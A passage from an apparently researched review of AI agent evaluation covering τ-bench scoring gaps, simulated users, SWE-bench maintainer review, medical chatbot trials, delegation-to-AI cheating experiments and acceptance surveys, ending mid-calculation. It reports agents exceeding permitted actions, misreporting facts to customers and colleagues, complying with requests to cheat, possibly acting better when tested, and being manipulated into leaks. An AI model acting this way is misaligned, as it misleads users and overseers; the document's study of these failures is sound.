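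Other designers score both sides. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) presents HICO-Bench, a benchmark of everyday coordination that tests whether the agreed plan fits both participants' private conditions and whether their conversation supports it. That standard seems closer to what a clinic needs, since a booking the patient cannot keep is also bad for the clinic. It works less well when the participants' interests conflict, as they do over a price.

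### Keeping to a business's rules

The τ-bench benchmarks measure whether a customer service agent follows its employer's written policy. The second version, τ²-bench, added a telecom setting in which the customer also has tools, so the agent must talk the customer through repairing their own phone. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes each task as requiring the agent either to make a correct change or to refuse a request that the policy forbids.

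OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to AI models, continuously runs the airline tasks from the second version of *τ-bench*. GPT-5.1 led with 80.0% on 20 November 2026. A run scores 0 unless the database is correct and the agent's messages include the required text. In one task, an agent correctly moved five bookings to a cheaper cabin but scored 0 because it told the customer that this saved $14,965 instead of $23,553.

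The checker tests much less when the agent should refuse. In one task, a customer wants to cancel a ticket that the policy does not allow anyone to cancel. The database must stay unchanged and no text is required, so an agent that ignores the customer passes. In one run, GPT-4o mini passed by looking up the booking and explaining the rule. In another, it cancelled the ticket and promised a refund of $208.

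Newer tasks are harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) presented a banking version of τ-bench. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, sells customer service agents, and its staff contributed to the new version. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge* page, the agent has to find its instructions among 698 documents, and the average task requires information from about 19 of them. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model passed 25.5% of tasks on the first attempt and 9.3% on all four attempts. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%. The newest first-attempt scores, from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page, are 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max, 50.7% for Grok 4.6 and 50.5% for Muse Spark 1.3.

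Some agents fail by doing too much. Sierra reports that many models carry out the expected actions and then add others that the customer never permitted, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a new card. The undergraduates who used OpenClaw similarly complained that it sent email without showing them first. A database comparison can detect an unrequested action because the action leaves a record, but it misses a false statement that leaves no record, unless the statement replaces required text.

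### Passing the task and failing the customer

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how much such scoring misses. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, four times each. They then applied six further checks to every conversation:

- whether the agent's actions complied with the policy
- whether it described the policy accurately
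- whether it really did what it claimed to have done
- whether it reported prices, dates and other data correctly
- whether it respected the customer's stated wishes
- whether it answered the customer's direct questions

A run counted as a success only if the agent completed the task and passed all six.

| Model | Retail, original | Retail, with checks | Airline, original | Airline, with checks |
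|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes under the original scoring contained at least one violation, depending on the model and the setting. The checks also changed the ranking. Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking on retail tasks under the original scoring but came well behind it with the checks. A shop relying on the benchmark score alone would have picked Mistral-Large-3, which misinformed customers more often.

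In one of the airline runs, a customer complained about a delayed flight and falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the customer's profile, which listed a regular membership. The customer insisted and asked for somebody more senior. GPT-5 passed the case to a human colleague with a summary that began "Gold member". The benchmark gave full marks because the agent had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged. The colleague, relying on the summary, might well have paid compensation that the customer was not entitled to.

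In another run, Kimi-K2-Thinking left the database exactly as the benchmark required and got full marks. But it told the customer that a flight leaving at 11 pm left at 5 pm. When the tool rejected the payment method the customer had chosen for a refund, the model switched to a different one without asking.

The violations in these two runs are serious, but the six checks count every violation equally. Kimi-K2-Thinking also failed a run for saying that a basic economy ticket cannot be changed, without mentioning an exception for cabin upgrades. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that weighting violations by severity would be an improvement. The figures measure how often violations occurred, and a deployer would need to read the transcripts to judge how serious they were.

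GPT-5, one of the three language models under test, also did most of the checking. The researchers reviewed all 131 airline runs that it had flagged as corrupt successes and agreed with it in 94% to 95% of them. False alarms are therefore a minor problem, but the review doesn't show how many violations GPT-5 missed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) finds that language models systematically fail to spot cases in which an agent wrongly reports that it has finished a task. If GPT-5 has the same weakness, the true rate of corrupt success is higher than the rate in the table.

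All three models had perfect scores for tone and for protecting personal data. Their replies were polite even when they were wrong, which may make the errors harder for customers to notice.

### Sharing information appropriately

The perfect privacy scores are less impressive than they look, because the agent in τ-bench talks to one customer about that customer's own bookings and could improperly reveal information to hardly anyone except staff. The clinic's agent, by contrast, might write the reason for a scan into a calendar that the patient's manager can read.

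Under contextual integrity, whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on who receives it, so a better test has to include several possible recipients. The evaluators decide in advance what the agent knows and which facts each recipient may learn, and a scorer then searches the agent's messages for facts the recipient should not have learned. To test for the clinic's problem, they could give the agent a patient's scan result, a radiologist's inbox and a work calendar, and ask it to arrange the appointment.

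An agent that shares nothing would pass any test that only counted leaks, so *CalBench* (2026) measures coordination as well as privacy. Its agents have to agree on meeting times while disrupting existing plans as little as possible. It compares their schedule with the best one that a planner with full information could find, and compares the agents with conventional scheduling methods that use no language model. The second comparison matters to deployers because, if older software can arrange the same meetings, there may be little reason to give calendar access to an agent that might leak private details.

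In a harsher version of SocialReasoning-Bench, some of the agents requesting meetings try to extract private calendar details or book times the user does not want. Apart from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the models rarely refused to deal with these agents. They refused more often in the marketplace tasks, and Microsoft suggests that bad intent is harder to recognise in a social request. The published results include refusal rates and outcomes but no leak rate, so they show that manipulation worked but not how much private information it exposed.

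### What simulated tests are good for

OpenRouter uses the same policy, simulated customer and grading for every model, so large differences between models are easy to trust, and a buyer can safely prefer a score of 80% to one of 45%. There is little reason to prefer 80% to 79%, because the results for a single entry often vary by one to three points between runs. The first 30 entries on OpenRouter's airline list are within about four points of one another.

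Simulation also makes rare situations easy to study. Evaluators can't arrange for real customers to lie about their status or to cancel because of a death in the family, and it would be wrong to experiment on the bereaved, but they can run a simulated version a hundred times. They can also test attacks in a laboratory without putting real users at risk. When Microsoft's researchers attacked a network of agents in earlier work, a single malicious message spread from agent to agent and led them to disclose private data.

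### Whose norms the scorer contains

τ-bench encodes the rules of an imaginary company. In one airline task, a customer wants to cancel a basic economy ticket because of a family emergency, and the correct response is to refuse. An agent that gave in would fail, even though plenty of passengers would think better of the airline for it. A high score is therefore evidence that an agent obeys its deployer, and whether the deployer's rules treat people decently is a separate question.

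SocialReasoning-Bench expresses its norms as a list of steps that a competent advocate would take. Microsoft notes that the scenarios are in English and reflect American business, while customs about negotiation, privacy and hierarchy vary widely between cultures. An agent earns due diligence points for opening with its user's favourite slot and conceding slowly, but people in some offices would consider this rude.

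Translating a test does not solve this. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, criticises an earlier extension to five other languages for relying mainly on machine translation, which made the conversations unnatural. J-tau instead adapts the whole benchmark to Japan. Such versions are worth having, but each one takes work to make.

### Whether simulated people behave like real ones

OpenRouter reports that its simulated customers sometimes end a conversation before the agent has finished, reveal their hidden instructions or keep a stuck agent going until the run hits its 200-step limit. Changing the model that plays the customer also changes the scores, which is one reason τ²-bench results from different papers rarely match.

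Because of these faults, an agent can score well for the wrong conduct. In its run with the family emergency, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel the ticket and then offered to book a new flight, which the policy allowed. The customer agreed, but the simulator ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 never made the booking. It received full marks because the database had not changed. Cao and colleagues point out that it would have scored 0 if it had made the booking the customer wanted.

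Benchmark designers can repair errors like this one. Sierra has incorporated many corrections from users into the airline, retail and telecom tasks, although J-tau reports that τ-bench still contains tasks that are impossible or have more than one right answer. A harder problem is that a simulated customer may be unrealistic in ways that nobody notices in a transcript. It may be more patient than a real customer or state its wishes more clearly, and it types instead of speaking. When Sierra tested voice agents, they did worse than text agents even with clear audio, and much worse with realistic noise. Once an agent had misheard a name or an email address, everything after it failed. Many of the clinic's patients would telephone, and a text benchmark would overestimate how well the agent serves them.

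Evaluators can only find out how closely simulated customers resemble real ones by testing the same agent with both. Until they do, a failure in a simulated test is stronger evidence than a pass. Giving the wrong departure time is an error with any customer, but an agent that does well with a simulated customer who is patient and articulate may still struggle with a frightened caller.

### Whether the agent suspects a test

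An agent might also behave better because it detects that it is being tested. τ-bench's tasks are public and may be in the training data, and the opening request in SocialReasoning-Bench always clashes with the user's calendar. These clues could lead a model to follow the policy more carefully than it would in real use.

None of the scores above can rule this out, because they are based only on what the agent did and said, and a careful agent would produce the same transcript as one that is careful only when observed. Evaluators can vary the clues, for example by rewriting genuine customer requests with the names changed, and check whether the agent's conduct changes too. A large change would be strong evidence of a problem, but finding no change would be weaker evidence that there is none, because the agent might have recognised both versions as tests, or neither.

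## Experiments in which people use, instruct or judge the system

Evaluators can use real people in the roles that software fills in a simulated test. People can judge an agent's finished work, use a system to make their own decisions, or instruct an agent while researchers record their requests. Experiments of each kind have found problems that a success rate would not show. Software maintainers rejected many AI-written changes that had passed their tests, members of the public gained little from chatbots that could produce the right answer, and people cheated more often when a machine did the reporting for them.

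### Maintainers and code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. An agent receives a description of a problem and a copy of the project's code, and writes a change to solve the problem. A program then runs tests on the changed code. In a real project, a maintainer (someone who looks after the code) also has to accept the change. Maintainers care about whether other people will be able to read and extend the code, as well as whether it passes the tests.

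METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in March 2026 that compared the two standards. It recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest). They reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR told them that people had written some of the changes they would see, but not which ones. They either accepted each change or asked for revisions and gave their main reason.

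Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR used the other 31, which covered 27 tasks, to check whether good work was failing the tests, and found only one task where it had. It therefore counted every change that failed the tests as one a maintainer would also reject.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so a rejection may reflect the reviewer as much as the code. To allow for this, METR had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted months or years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%. The adjusted rate was on average about 24 percentage points below the automated score, compared with about 35 points without the adjustment. These gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have accepted about 23% of their attempts, or 34%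 after the adjustment.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers would wrongly refuse good AI-written changes as often as they refused human-written ones. It also depends on only 47 reviews, which gives the 68% a margin of error of roughly 13 points. The gap would shrink to about 16 points at 55% and grow to about 30 at 81%, so it is real but its size is uncertain. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes from their own projects, which would have made the baseline too high and the gap too wide.

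METR also made the review easier for the agents by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to supply. It got very similar results with a softer standard, which counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

Maintainers refused some changes because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, others because they broke other parts of the software, and others because they did not solve the problem. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more cases where its changes passed the tests and did not work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

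These reasons have different implications for the benchmark. If a change passes without solving the problem, the tests are too weak, and somebody can write better ones. A change that works but is twice as long as it should be fails a standard that the project has but the tests do not check. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. This variation could easily come from the tasks, which differed between projects, or from the reviewers, since each project had only one or two, so it does not show that pytest is the strictest community.

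SWE-bench also has more ordinary faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that SWE-bench Verified no longer meaningfully measures software development ability. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, and the best models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The company then audited that benchmark, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests rejected correct solutions for lacking details that the instructions never mentioned, while others accepted incomplete solutions. Fixing these tasks would make the score a better measure of whether code works, but maintainers could still reject working code for its style.

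METR does not present its result as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt at each task and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and maintainers may change their standards as agents write and review more of the code. The maintainers' decisions were also hypothetical, unlike those that public projects record when agents contribute to them.

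### The public and medical chatbots

A maintainer can judge a finished change by reading it, but medical advice is harder to judge this way because its value depends on what the patient says beforehand and does afterwards. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK to test whether chatbots help people decide what to do about their symptoms. The systems only answered questions, so they were not agents, but an agent that books appointments would also rely on what a patient tells it.

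Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that each scenario might involve. Participants played the patient, chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had led to their choice.

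The trial randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group was significantly better at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times those of the people using the models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the control group named one in 47% of cases. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right action, and most people in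 every group chose the wrong one.

The conversations show where the models' knowledge got lost.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned by the model during the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named in the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

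Part of the loss happened because participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message contained only part of the necessary information. Participants supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this scenario were signs of bleeding around the brain. One also mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly recommended emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room, whereas a doctor would have asked how the headache started.

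The rest of the loss happened after the chatbot had mentioned the right condition. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they picked out the correct suggestions hardly better than chance.

The fall from 94.9% to under 34.5%, the most quoted result, isn't a like-for-like comparison. The models working alone were given a tidy description written by doctors, which no patient would provide. An answer also counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so longer answers were more likely to be marked correct. The comparison with the control group is more reliable because both groups were ordinary people who saw the same scenarios and answered the same questions.

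GPT-4o's users were also more likely than the control group to say that they would recommend chatbots to family and friends for medical purposes, even though they had just done worse than the control group at identifying what was wrong. A survey of their opinions would have shown that the product was popular, but not that its users had done worse.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted the result. They scored the models on 236 relevant questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right.

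The researchers then replaced the participants with copies of GPT-4o playing patients, much as the τ-bench benchmarks use a model to play customers. The simulated patients did much better than the real ones, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. Across scenarios, their success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of real people, and their success at choosing an action was only weakly related. The simulated patients also behaved too much alike, with either all ten or none choosing the right action in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. This is direct evidence for the worry that simulated customers behave unlike real ones, at least for simulators of that generation.

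The participants were paid £2.25 to pretend they had symptoms. A person who is ill might describe the symptoms more fully, or might be too frightened to describe them well. The scenarios also covered common conditions, for which a search engine works well, so chatbots might have more of an advantage with rare ones.

### Newer models and trained users

The trial ran between August and October 2024, and all three of its models are now old. More recent studies suggest that how a chatbot conducts the conversation matters as well as its knowledge.

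In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a symptom-checking agent from Google. One version, based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, let the user lead the conversation. The other four interviewed the user before giving their final assessment, using either standard questions from medical training or questions they chose themselves. The interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one. Whether the agent asked the standard questions or chose its own made no significant difference.

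This supports Bean and colleagues' explanation of the problem, since asking questions recovers information that users do not volunteer. But the trial measured whether the agent's top five diagnoses included the correct one, not what users concluded from the list. It also had no group without AI. The researchers could check accuracy only for the 1,228 participants who reported a diagnosis from a clinician, and a panel of clinicians checked 517 of those cases.

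Some models from 2026 still give advice too early. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in July 2026 with four scripted patients, whose first messages were short and sounded harmless. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model recommended home care before the patient had answered any questions. When one patient wrote about vomiting and possible food poisoning, none of the models asked at first about chronic illness or medication, though the patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection.

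A short instruction to ask questions first reduced the 9 cases to none. It was less effective at getting the models to ask the right questions, since only one of the three then asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication at the start. The patients were scripted or simulated, and each case ran once per model and condition, so the study shows that the behavior persists but does not measure how often it harms anyone.

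Google has also tested a chatbot with real patients, in a study funded by its parent company. The chatbot took medical histories from 98 people before their appointments at a Boston clinic, while doctors watched the conversations live. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the doctors never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that the chatbot's suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. Unlike the Oxford participants, these patients had real symptoms, but the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether they were better off than patients who saw only a doctor.

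None of these studies repeats the Oxford comparison with a current model. A registered trial in China, *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, comes closest in design. It randomly assigns members of the public to DeepSeek or a search engine and compares the accuracy of their self-diagnoses and decisions about care.

Users with some medical training can get much more from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. Presumably they knew which findings to report and could recognise a good answer, though working from prepared cases may also have helped. But in *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, a small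 randomised pilot, teams of students with access to a model were no faster or more accurate than teams without it. Teams with access talked less among themselves and often deferred to the model, and in 3 of the 18 scenarios every team that used it chose a wrong answer.

Deference is a risk for qualified doctors too. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians on skin conditions without warning them that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. Access to the model improved their accuracy overall but also led them to rely on it when they should not have.

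### People who let a machine cheat for them

Everyone in the medical trials wanted the right answer, but a person instructing an agent may also want something improper. For example, a patient who would never lie to a receptionist might tell an agent to get the earliest appointment it can, and not ask how it did so. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether people cheat more when a machine acts for them.

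Most of the experiments used a game in which participants saw ten die rolls on a screen, reported each number and earned that many cents. The rolls were the same for everyone and added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting a six every time earned 60. Researchers have used this game in hundreds of studies, and its results predict real behaviour such as dodging fares on public transport.

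In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people in the United States to one of four conditions, in which they either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program report for them.

| Who reports, and how the participant instructs the machine | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant reports | 95% |
| A machine follows rules that give the number to report for each roll | about 75% |
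| A machine learns from one of three sets of examples, which the participant picks | about 50% |
| A machine follows a dial that runs from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern as in the first study. The first study is better evidence about cause, because people who choose to delegate may differ from those who don't.

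Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how cheating affects people's opinion of themselves. Someone who writes a rule has to spell out the lie, for example by telling the machine to report a six when the die shows a one, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine and think better of themselves. This fits the big drop in honesty from rules to goals. It explains less well the 20-point drop when people had to write the rules, a result the researchers had not expected.

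One possible weakness of the 15% figure is that only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people choosing at random would appear honest about 14% of the time. Random choice would also put only a sixth of those who chose another setting at the far end of the dial, but *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that between a third and a half of them went that far. Many participants therefore seem to have wanted the machine to cheat, although some who chose middle settings may not have considered their choice dishonest.

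The comparison is between delegating to a machine and acting for oneself, so it doesn't show that people treat machines differently from human helpers. To test that, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no significant difference between those for humans and those for machines.

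They repeated this with a tax game, in which people earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, 35% of which they owed to the Red Cross. The difference was small: on average, people intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and humans to declare 85.0%. Nobody tested how people behave when they can set a dial for a human helper, so vague instructions may cause most of the dishonesty, whether a human or a machine receives them.

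Human helpers followed dishonest instructions much less often than machine helpers did. Both followed instructions to be honest in over 96% of cases. When told to cheat as much as possible, human helpers complied 42% of the time in the die game and 26% in the tax game, while GPT-4 complied 93% and 61% of the time. The humans would have earned a bonus for complying, so many of them gave up money to stay honest. The pattern held when each type of helper received the instructions written for the other.

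Köbis and colleagues then tried adding warnings to the language models' instructions. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness had a limited effect. The most effective warning, placed at the end of the user's message, stated that the model was not permitted to misreport die rolls under any circumstances. Deployers can rarely rely on such a specific warning, because they would have to foresee the particular form of cheating. GPT-4 usually refused to cheat after any of the warnings, but in the die game the three newer models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, mostly kept complying with requests to cheat unless they received the specific prohibition.

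The stakes were tiny, and people might behave better or worse with a real tax return. All the participants were in the United States, and the games left out the working relationships in which people usually delegate. Of the participants who had tried both delegating the task and doing it themselves, 74% said they would rather do it themselves in future.

### What better models could change

The three main experiments tested models that developers have since replaced, so readers can infer little about current systems from their exact figures. Some of the underlying problems should shrink as models improve, but others have causes outside the model.

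An agent can learn to write shorter code that follows a project's conventions, and with a round of feedback it might already satisfy many maintainers. METR's data do not show whether the gap between maintainers' acceptance and the automated score is closing. Acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the score, but the difference was barely distinguishable from chance, and it shrank when METR included only the best model at each date. Even if agents close the gap, maintainers can change what they want, so a project would need to repeat the blind review from time to time.

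More medical knowledge would have done little for the people in the Oxford trial, because the models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the facts. Better questioning should help more, and the results from Breda and colleagues suggest that developers can achieve much of this improvement by changing the agent's instructions. It is less clear whether models will get people to recognise and follow good advice. An agent could skip that step by acting on its own conclusion, for instance by booking an urgent appointment without waiting for the patient to decide. The patient might then object for the same reason as the students whose agent emailed a professor without showing them the message first.

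Developers can also train models to refuse dishonest requests, and the 93% compliance rate may already be out of date. Refusal works only if the model recognises the request as dishonest, which is harder when the principal has given it only a goal. The principal's conduct is the least likely of these problems to fade, because the principal decides to ask for cheating before the model does anything. More capable agents could make it worse, since they need less detailed instructions and so let people leave the method unstated more often.

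A deployer can partly control this through the interface. Before an assistant agent tells the clinic that a case is urgent, it could ask the patient to state the reason and confirm that it is true. Far more of Köbis and colleagues' participants stayed honest when they had to spell out what the machine would report, though the study did not test a step like this one.

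## Survey studies of which uses people find acceptable, and why

A survey can cover hundreds of uses of AI, while an experiment can usually test only a few because participants have to do something with each one. Survey respondents only read a short description of each use, called a vignette, and rate it. Researchers often call these ratings "acceptability", but they measure acceptance.

People may reject a use only because they doubt that AI can do the job. Some researchers therefore ask respondents to assume that the system performs well. If respondents accept this assumption, any remaining objections have another cause.

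### Jobs people would hand to AI

Harvard researchers Friis and Riley (2025) surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations for their working paper *Performance or Principle*. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, each participant rated a sample of the occupations twice, first for AI as it is now and then for AI that does the job better than a human at lower cost. The public supported automating 30% of occupations with current AI and 58% with the better, cheaper AI.

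Friis and Riley also developed a scale from 1 to 7 for moral repugnance, the sense that using AI for something is inherently wrong whatever its benefits. The blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists the highest and lowest scores. Clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86, and marriage and family therapists 5.64. File clerks had the lowest score, 2.17. Switchboard operators, perhaps the nearest match to the clinic's booking agent, scored 2.52. Friis and Riley class about 12% of occupations as off-limits however good the AI becomes.

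That leaves about 30% of occupations that people did not find repugnant to automate but still did not want automated, even with better and cheaper AI. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (SUFE Academic Newsletter, 2026) gives bakers, sports medicine physicians and nuclear reactor operators as examples.

Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance comes from doubts about performance, but this middle group makes that conclusion less certain. At first, 70% of occupations lacked public support. When respondents imagined better and cheaper AI, 40% of these (28% of all occupations) gained enough support, while the other 60% did not. Support may have risen for many of the remaining occupations, but not enough. Respondents may also have doubted that an AI could run a reactor safely, even when asked to imagine a better one. But the percentages alone do not show that performance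 was the main obstacle.

The description of the AI for the second rating also changed quality and price together, so we can't tell which one affected people's answers. Asking the same people the same question twice, with only the description of the AI changed, may suggest to them that their answer should change. Because each participant rated ten occupations, each occupation received only about 25 pairs of ratings, so the results are much firmer for the labour market as a whole than for a single occupation such as baker.

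People were far more comfortable with AI that helps a worker than with AI that replaces one. The SUFE Academic Newsletter reports that 94% of respondents favoured using current AI to assist human work, and nearly 96% favoured using more advanced AI this way. A clinic can therefore expect less opposition to an agent that drafts messages for a receptionist than to one that replaces the receptionist.

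The jobs that people protected tend to pay more and to employ more White workers and more women, so Friis and Riley warn that public resistance could reinforce economic and racial inequality. The public's choices may therefore not be a reliable guide to which jobs deserve protection.

They did not ask participants about their own jobs, whereas *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) asked US workers specifically about AI agents automating tasks the workers perform themselves. Workers were positive about automating 46.1% of the tasks, even after considering job loss and reduced enjoyment. This figure is not directly comparable with the 30% of occupations, because a receptionist may want the filing automated and still want to keep the job.

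### Being glad that a service exists

Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, asked 200 US adults about agents that respond to people's emotions and behaviour. They told participants to assume each agent performed at least as well as an average human. The survey covered four situations, each with three versions of the agent: a chatbot, an autonomous robot and a robot that a person controls remotely.

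Participants said how far they agreed that they would seek out the service for themselves, that they would avoid it, and that they would be glad it existed for others who wanted it. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over the three versions of the agent, the results were:

| What the agent does | Would seek it out | Would avoid it | Glad it exists for others |
|---|---|---|---|
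| Alerts you when an elderly parent falls at home | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Gives you directions when you look confused in a hospital | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Monitors your emotions in hospital and alerts staff to distress | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Suggests breaks when you are overwhelmed with work at home | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.71 |

The ratings varied between situations, but neither the place nor the stakes explains why. The most and least popular services were both in the home, and the home and hospital averages for seeking a service out were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.56. The higher-stakes service was the more popular one at home but the less popular one in hospital. Each situation combined a place, a level of stakes and a job for the agent, and Mathur and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the three.

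In all 12 combinations, people were more positive about the service existing for others than about having it themselves. The average gap was 0.20, or 0.8 of a point on the original five-point scale. Asking people only whether a service should exist could therefore badly overestimate how many would use it.

The gap may reflect a lack of need rather than hidden dislike, since someone whose parents are young and healthy has no use for a fall alarm. Ratings for actively avoiding a service are better evidence of rejection, and they averaged below the midpoint for all 12 services. The question about others specified people who "wanted to use it", so the answers are little evidence of whether respondents would approve of a hospital monitoring the emotions of patients who had not asked for this.

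People still had privacy concerns when they assumed the robot was competent. While 76.5% would let an autonomous robot in their home process speech during a conversation if the data stayed in the home, only 4.5% would let a remotely controlled robot take continuous video and store it in the cloud. In every matched comparison, more people would share data with the autonomous robot than with the one a human controlled. Human oversight lets one more person see the data, though organisations often offer it as a reassurance.

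### Five qualities that predict the ratings

In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why people accept some uses of AI much more than others. They surveyed 589 US adults about 100 uses, including 20 ways of treating an AI, such as thanking it. Each participant saw 12 uses and ticked which of five qualities applied to each: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural or reducing accountability. They then rated how acceptable each use was from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. About 70 people rated each use.

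Average ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant. The researchers predicted each use's average rating from the share of people who had ticked each quality. They fitted a formula to 99 uses, predicted the rating of the remaining one, and repeated this for all 100. The predictions explained 91.4% of the variation in average ratings.

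With risk and benefit alone, the figure fell to 69.6%. People can therefore see little danger in a use and still object to it. Only 19% of participants thought it risky to have AI make an online dating profile more attractive, and 48% saw a benefit, but 84% called it dishonest. The use's average acceptability rating was 3.23, on the unacceptable side of neutral.

The 91.4% applies to averages over many people. Among individual ratings, only 36.7% of the variation came from differences between the uses, and the rest came from differences between people and from chance. A clinic could therefore use such a formula to estimate its patients' average opinion, but not to predict which patients would complain.

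The results could also be circular, because the same people ticked the qualities and rated the uses. Someone who dislikes a use might tick "risky" and "dishonest" just to express that dislike. To test for this, Eriksson and colleagues calculated the shares separately for people who found a use acceptable and people who found it unacceptable, then averaged the two. This kept a use from looking riskier just because more of its raters disliked it. The five qualities still explained 46.6% of the variation.

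This check may be too strict, because so few people accept the most unpopular uses that the shares among them depend on a handful of people. The qualities' real connection to the ratings is probably somewhere between the 46.6% and 91.4% figures. The two groups largely agreed about which uses were risky (a correlation of 0.69) but hardly at all about which were beneficial (0.20). Disagreements about a new agent may therefore be harder to settle when they are about its benefits than when they are about its risks.

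### Calculating a rating

Eriksson and colleagues also fitted a separate equation to the 40 uses in which an organisation employs AI:

Acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risk + 1.05 × benefit − 2.27 × dishonesty − 2.62 × unnaturalness − 0.99 × reduced accountability

Each quality is a number from 0 to 1, the share of people who ticked it. Suppose that a clinic describes its booking agent to a group of patients. Half call it risky, 60% see a benefit, 10% call it dishonest, 30% call it unnatural and 60% think it reduces accountability. These shares are invented, but they give a predicted rating of:

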